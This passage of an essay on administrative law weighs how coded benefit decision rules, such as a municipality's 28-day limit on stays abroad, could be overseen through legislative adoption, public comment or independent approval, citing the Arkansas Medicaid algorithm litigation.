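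According to *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025), legal rules in a modern state have clearly defined authors, and higher rules govern how they are made. People can also dispute the making of rules in law. The article sets automated decisions aside, but its description shows what is missing in the municipality. The 28-day limit has no recognisable author, and no procedure governed its creation. A court can reject the limit when a claimant appeals, but nobody could have complained earlier that the analyst had no power to make it.

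An agency can also divide the work internally, with one person interpreting the statute, another writing the code and a third deriving the test cases from the statute. This catches more mistakes than leaving everything to one team, but it doesn't replace an outside check, because all three people work for the same director.

### Coding as rule-making

If writing decision rules amounts to making policy, agencies could follow the procedure they use for other general rules. In the United States, federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed binding rule, invite comments from the public and respond to the important ones. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that programmers can change policy without taking these steps. She proposed review boards through which the public could comment on a system's design and testing.

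An Arkansas case shows that courts can enforce a duty of this kind. Nurses there used to decide how much home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups with a fixed number of hours. Several people who stood to lose many hours of care sued. The state's notice of the rule change had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. In November 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system, and in 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted the method properly.

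The people who sued only had to show that the state had skipped a step, which is much easier than proving that the algorithm had calculated their hours wrongly. The case also uncovered coding mistakes, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy. Public comment might have stopped the policy change, but it probably would not have uncovered those mistakes, because commenters would have seen a description of the method and not the program.

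Under American law, an agency does not need to invite comments on a rule that merely explains how it interprets existing law. This exception could defeat the duty to invite comments, because the municipality could describe its 28-day limit as such a rule. Whether the exception applies should depend on how the limit works. An official can depart from an explanation in a manual, but a program that stops every payment on day 29 makes the interpretation binding in practice.

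Comment procedures also favour people with time and organisation. A software supplier or an association of municipalities will respond to a consultation, while somebody who may have to look after a sick mother next year doesn't yet know that the rule concerns them. An agency can make commenting easier by publishing examples along with the decision rule. An example such as "A claimant who spends six weeks abroad with a sick parent loses the benefit from day 29" will prompt more useful comments than a page of specifications.

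The Dutch specification file could serve this purpose. Lokin argues that it would let people assess a bill's digital execution during the public consultation, before the text is final. *Legislation as Code* recommends a similar approach on a smaller scale, with an "incubator" or "sandbox" in which government, universities, companies and civil society groups build models of the law together and examine them before they are used.

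Public comment takes time, and a benefits system needs frequent changes. If a municipality had to consult the public about every date format, it would delay corrections that claimants need. Public comment makes most sense for decision rules that determine who gets a benefit and how much. Somebody again has to select those rules, and the agency shouldn't do it alone. A council member or a carers' organisation could have the right to request consultation on a rule the municipality has classed as technical.

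### The 28-day limit under three arrangements

Galetta and Hofmann explain that the law can control an automated system through detailed provisions beforehand, review of its output, or both. The candidates can divide this work in many ways. Parliament could adopt an official coded version together with the act. Alternatively, the municipality could publish its interpretation as a policy rule, invite comments and then have the rule coded, while the courts review decisions. Or an independent body could be required to approve the program before the municipality may use it.

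The table applies each arrangement to the original program's errors and to the epidemic.

| | Parliament adopts the code | Municipality publishes and consults | Independent body approves the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 justified long stays | Saved if a member asks about carers. Otherwise the limit may become law. | Saved if somebody objects to the draft, or later if a court rejects the rule | Probably found when lawyers compare the rule with the act |
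| 20 blank return dates | Probably missed | Missed unless the municipality publishes its default values | Probably found in tests |
| Ten people who had moved abroad | Probably accepted as a minor cost | Probably accepted as a minor cost | Found if the test cases include them |
| Borders close during an epidemic | Parliament has to amend the code | The executive can depart from its policy rule at once | A new version may have to wait for approval |

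The stakes are highest when parliament adopts the code. A single question from a member could protect carers throughout the country from the first day. If nobody asks it, carers can no longer rely on a court to read "temporary" more generously, because parliament has approved the number in the code.

Publication by the municipality gives more people a chance to notice the limit, but the results vary between municipalities. A city with an active carers' organisation may get useful comments, while a village may get none and keep the 28 days. The duty to depart from a policy rule in special circumstances still offers some protection. To fulfil that duty, the municipality has to ask claimants why they are abroad, and officials need a way to continue the payment. If the municipality fails in this duty, a court can annul a refusal without deciding how long a temporary stay may last.

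An independent body is the most likely to find the blank return dates, since its testers would fill in the form badly on purpose. Its lawyers could also report that the act contains no limit of 28 days. But they would have no mandate to decide whether a carer may stay away for two months or four. They would have to send that question back to the municipal executive, which could answer it in a policy rule and resubmit the program.

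The epidemic shows the drawback of this extra check. The executive could decide within a day that people stranded abroad by a border closure keep their benefit. If the body then needed six weeks to approve the new version of the program, officials would have to correct every payment by hand. Changes in the claimants' favour could instead take effect immediately and be approved afterwards, because delaying a review does less harm than delaying money that someone needs for rent.
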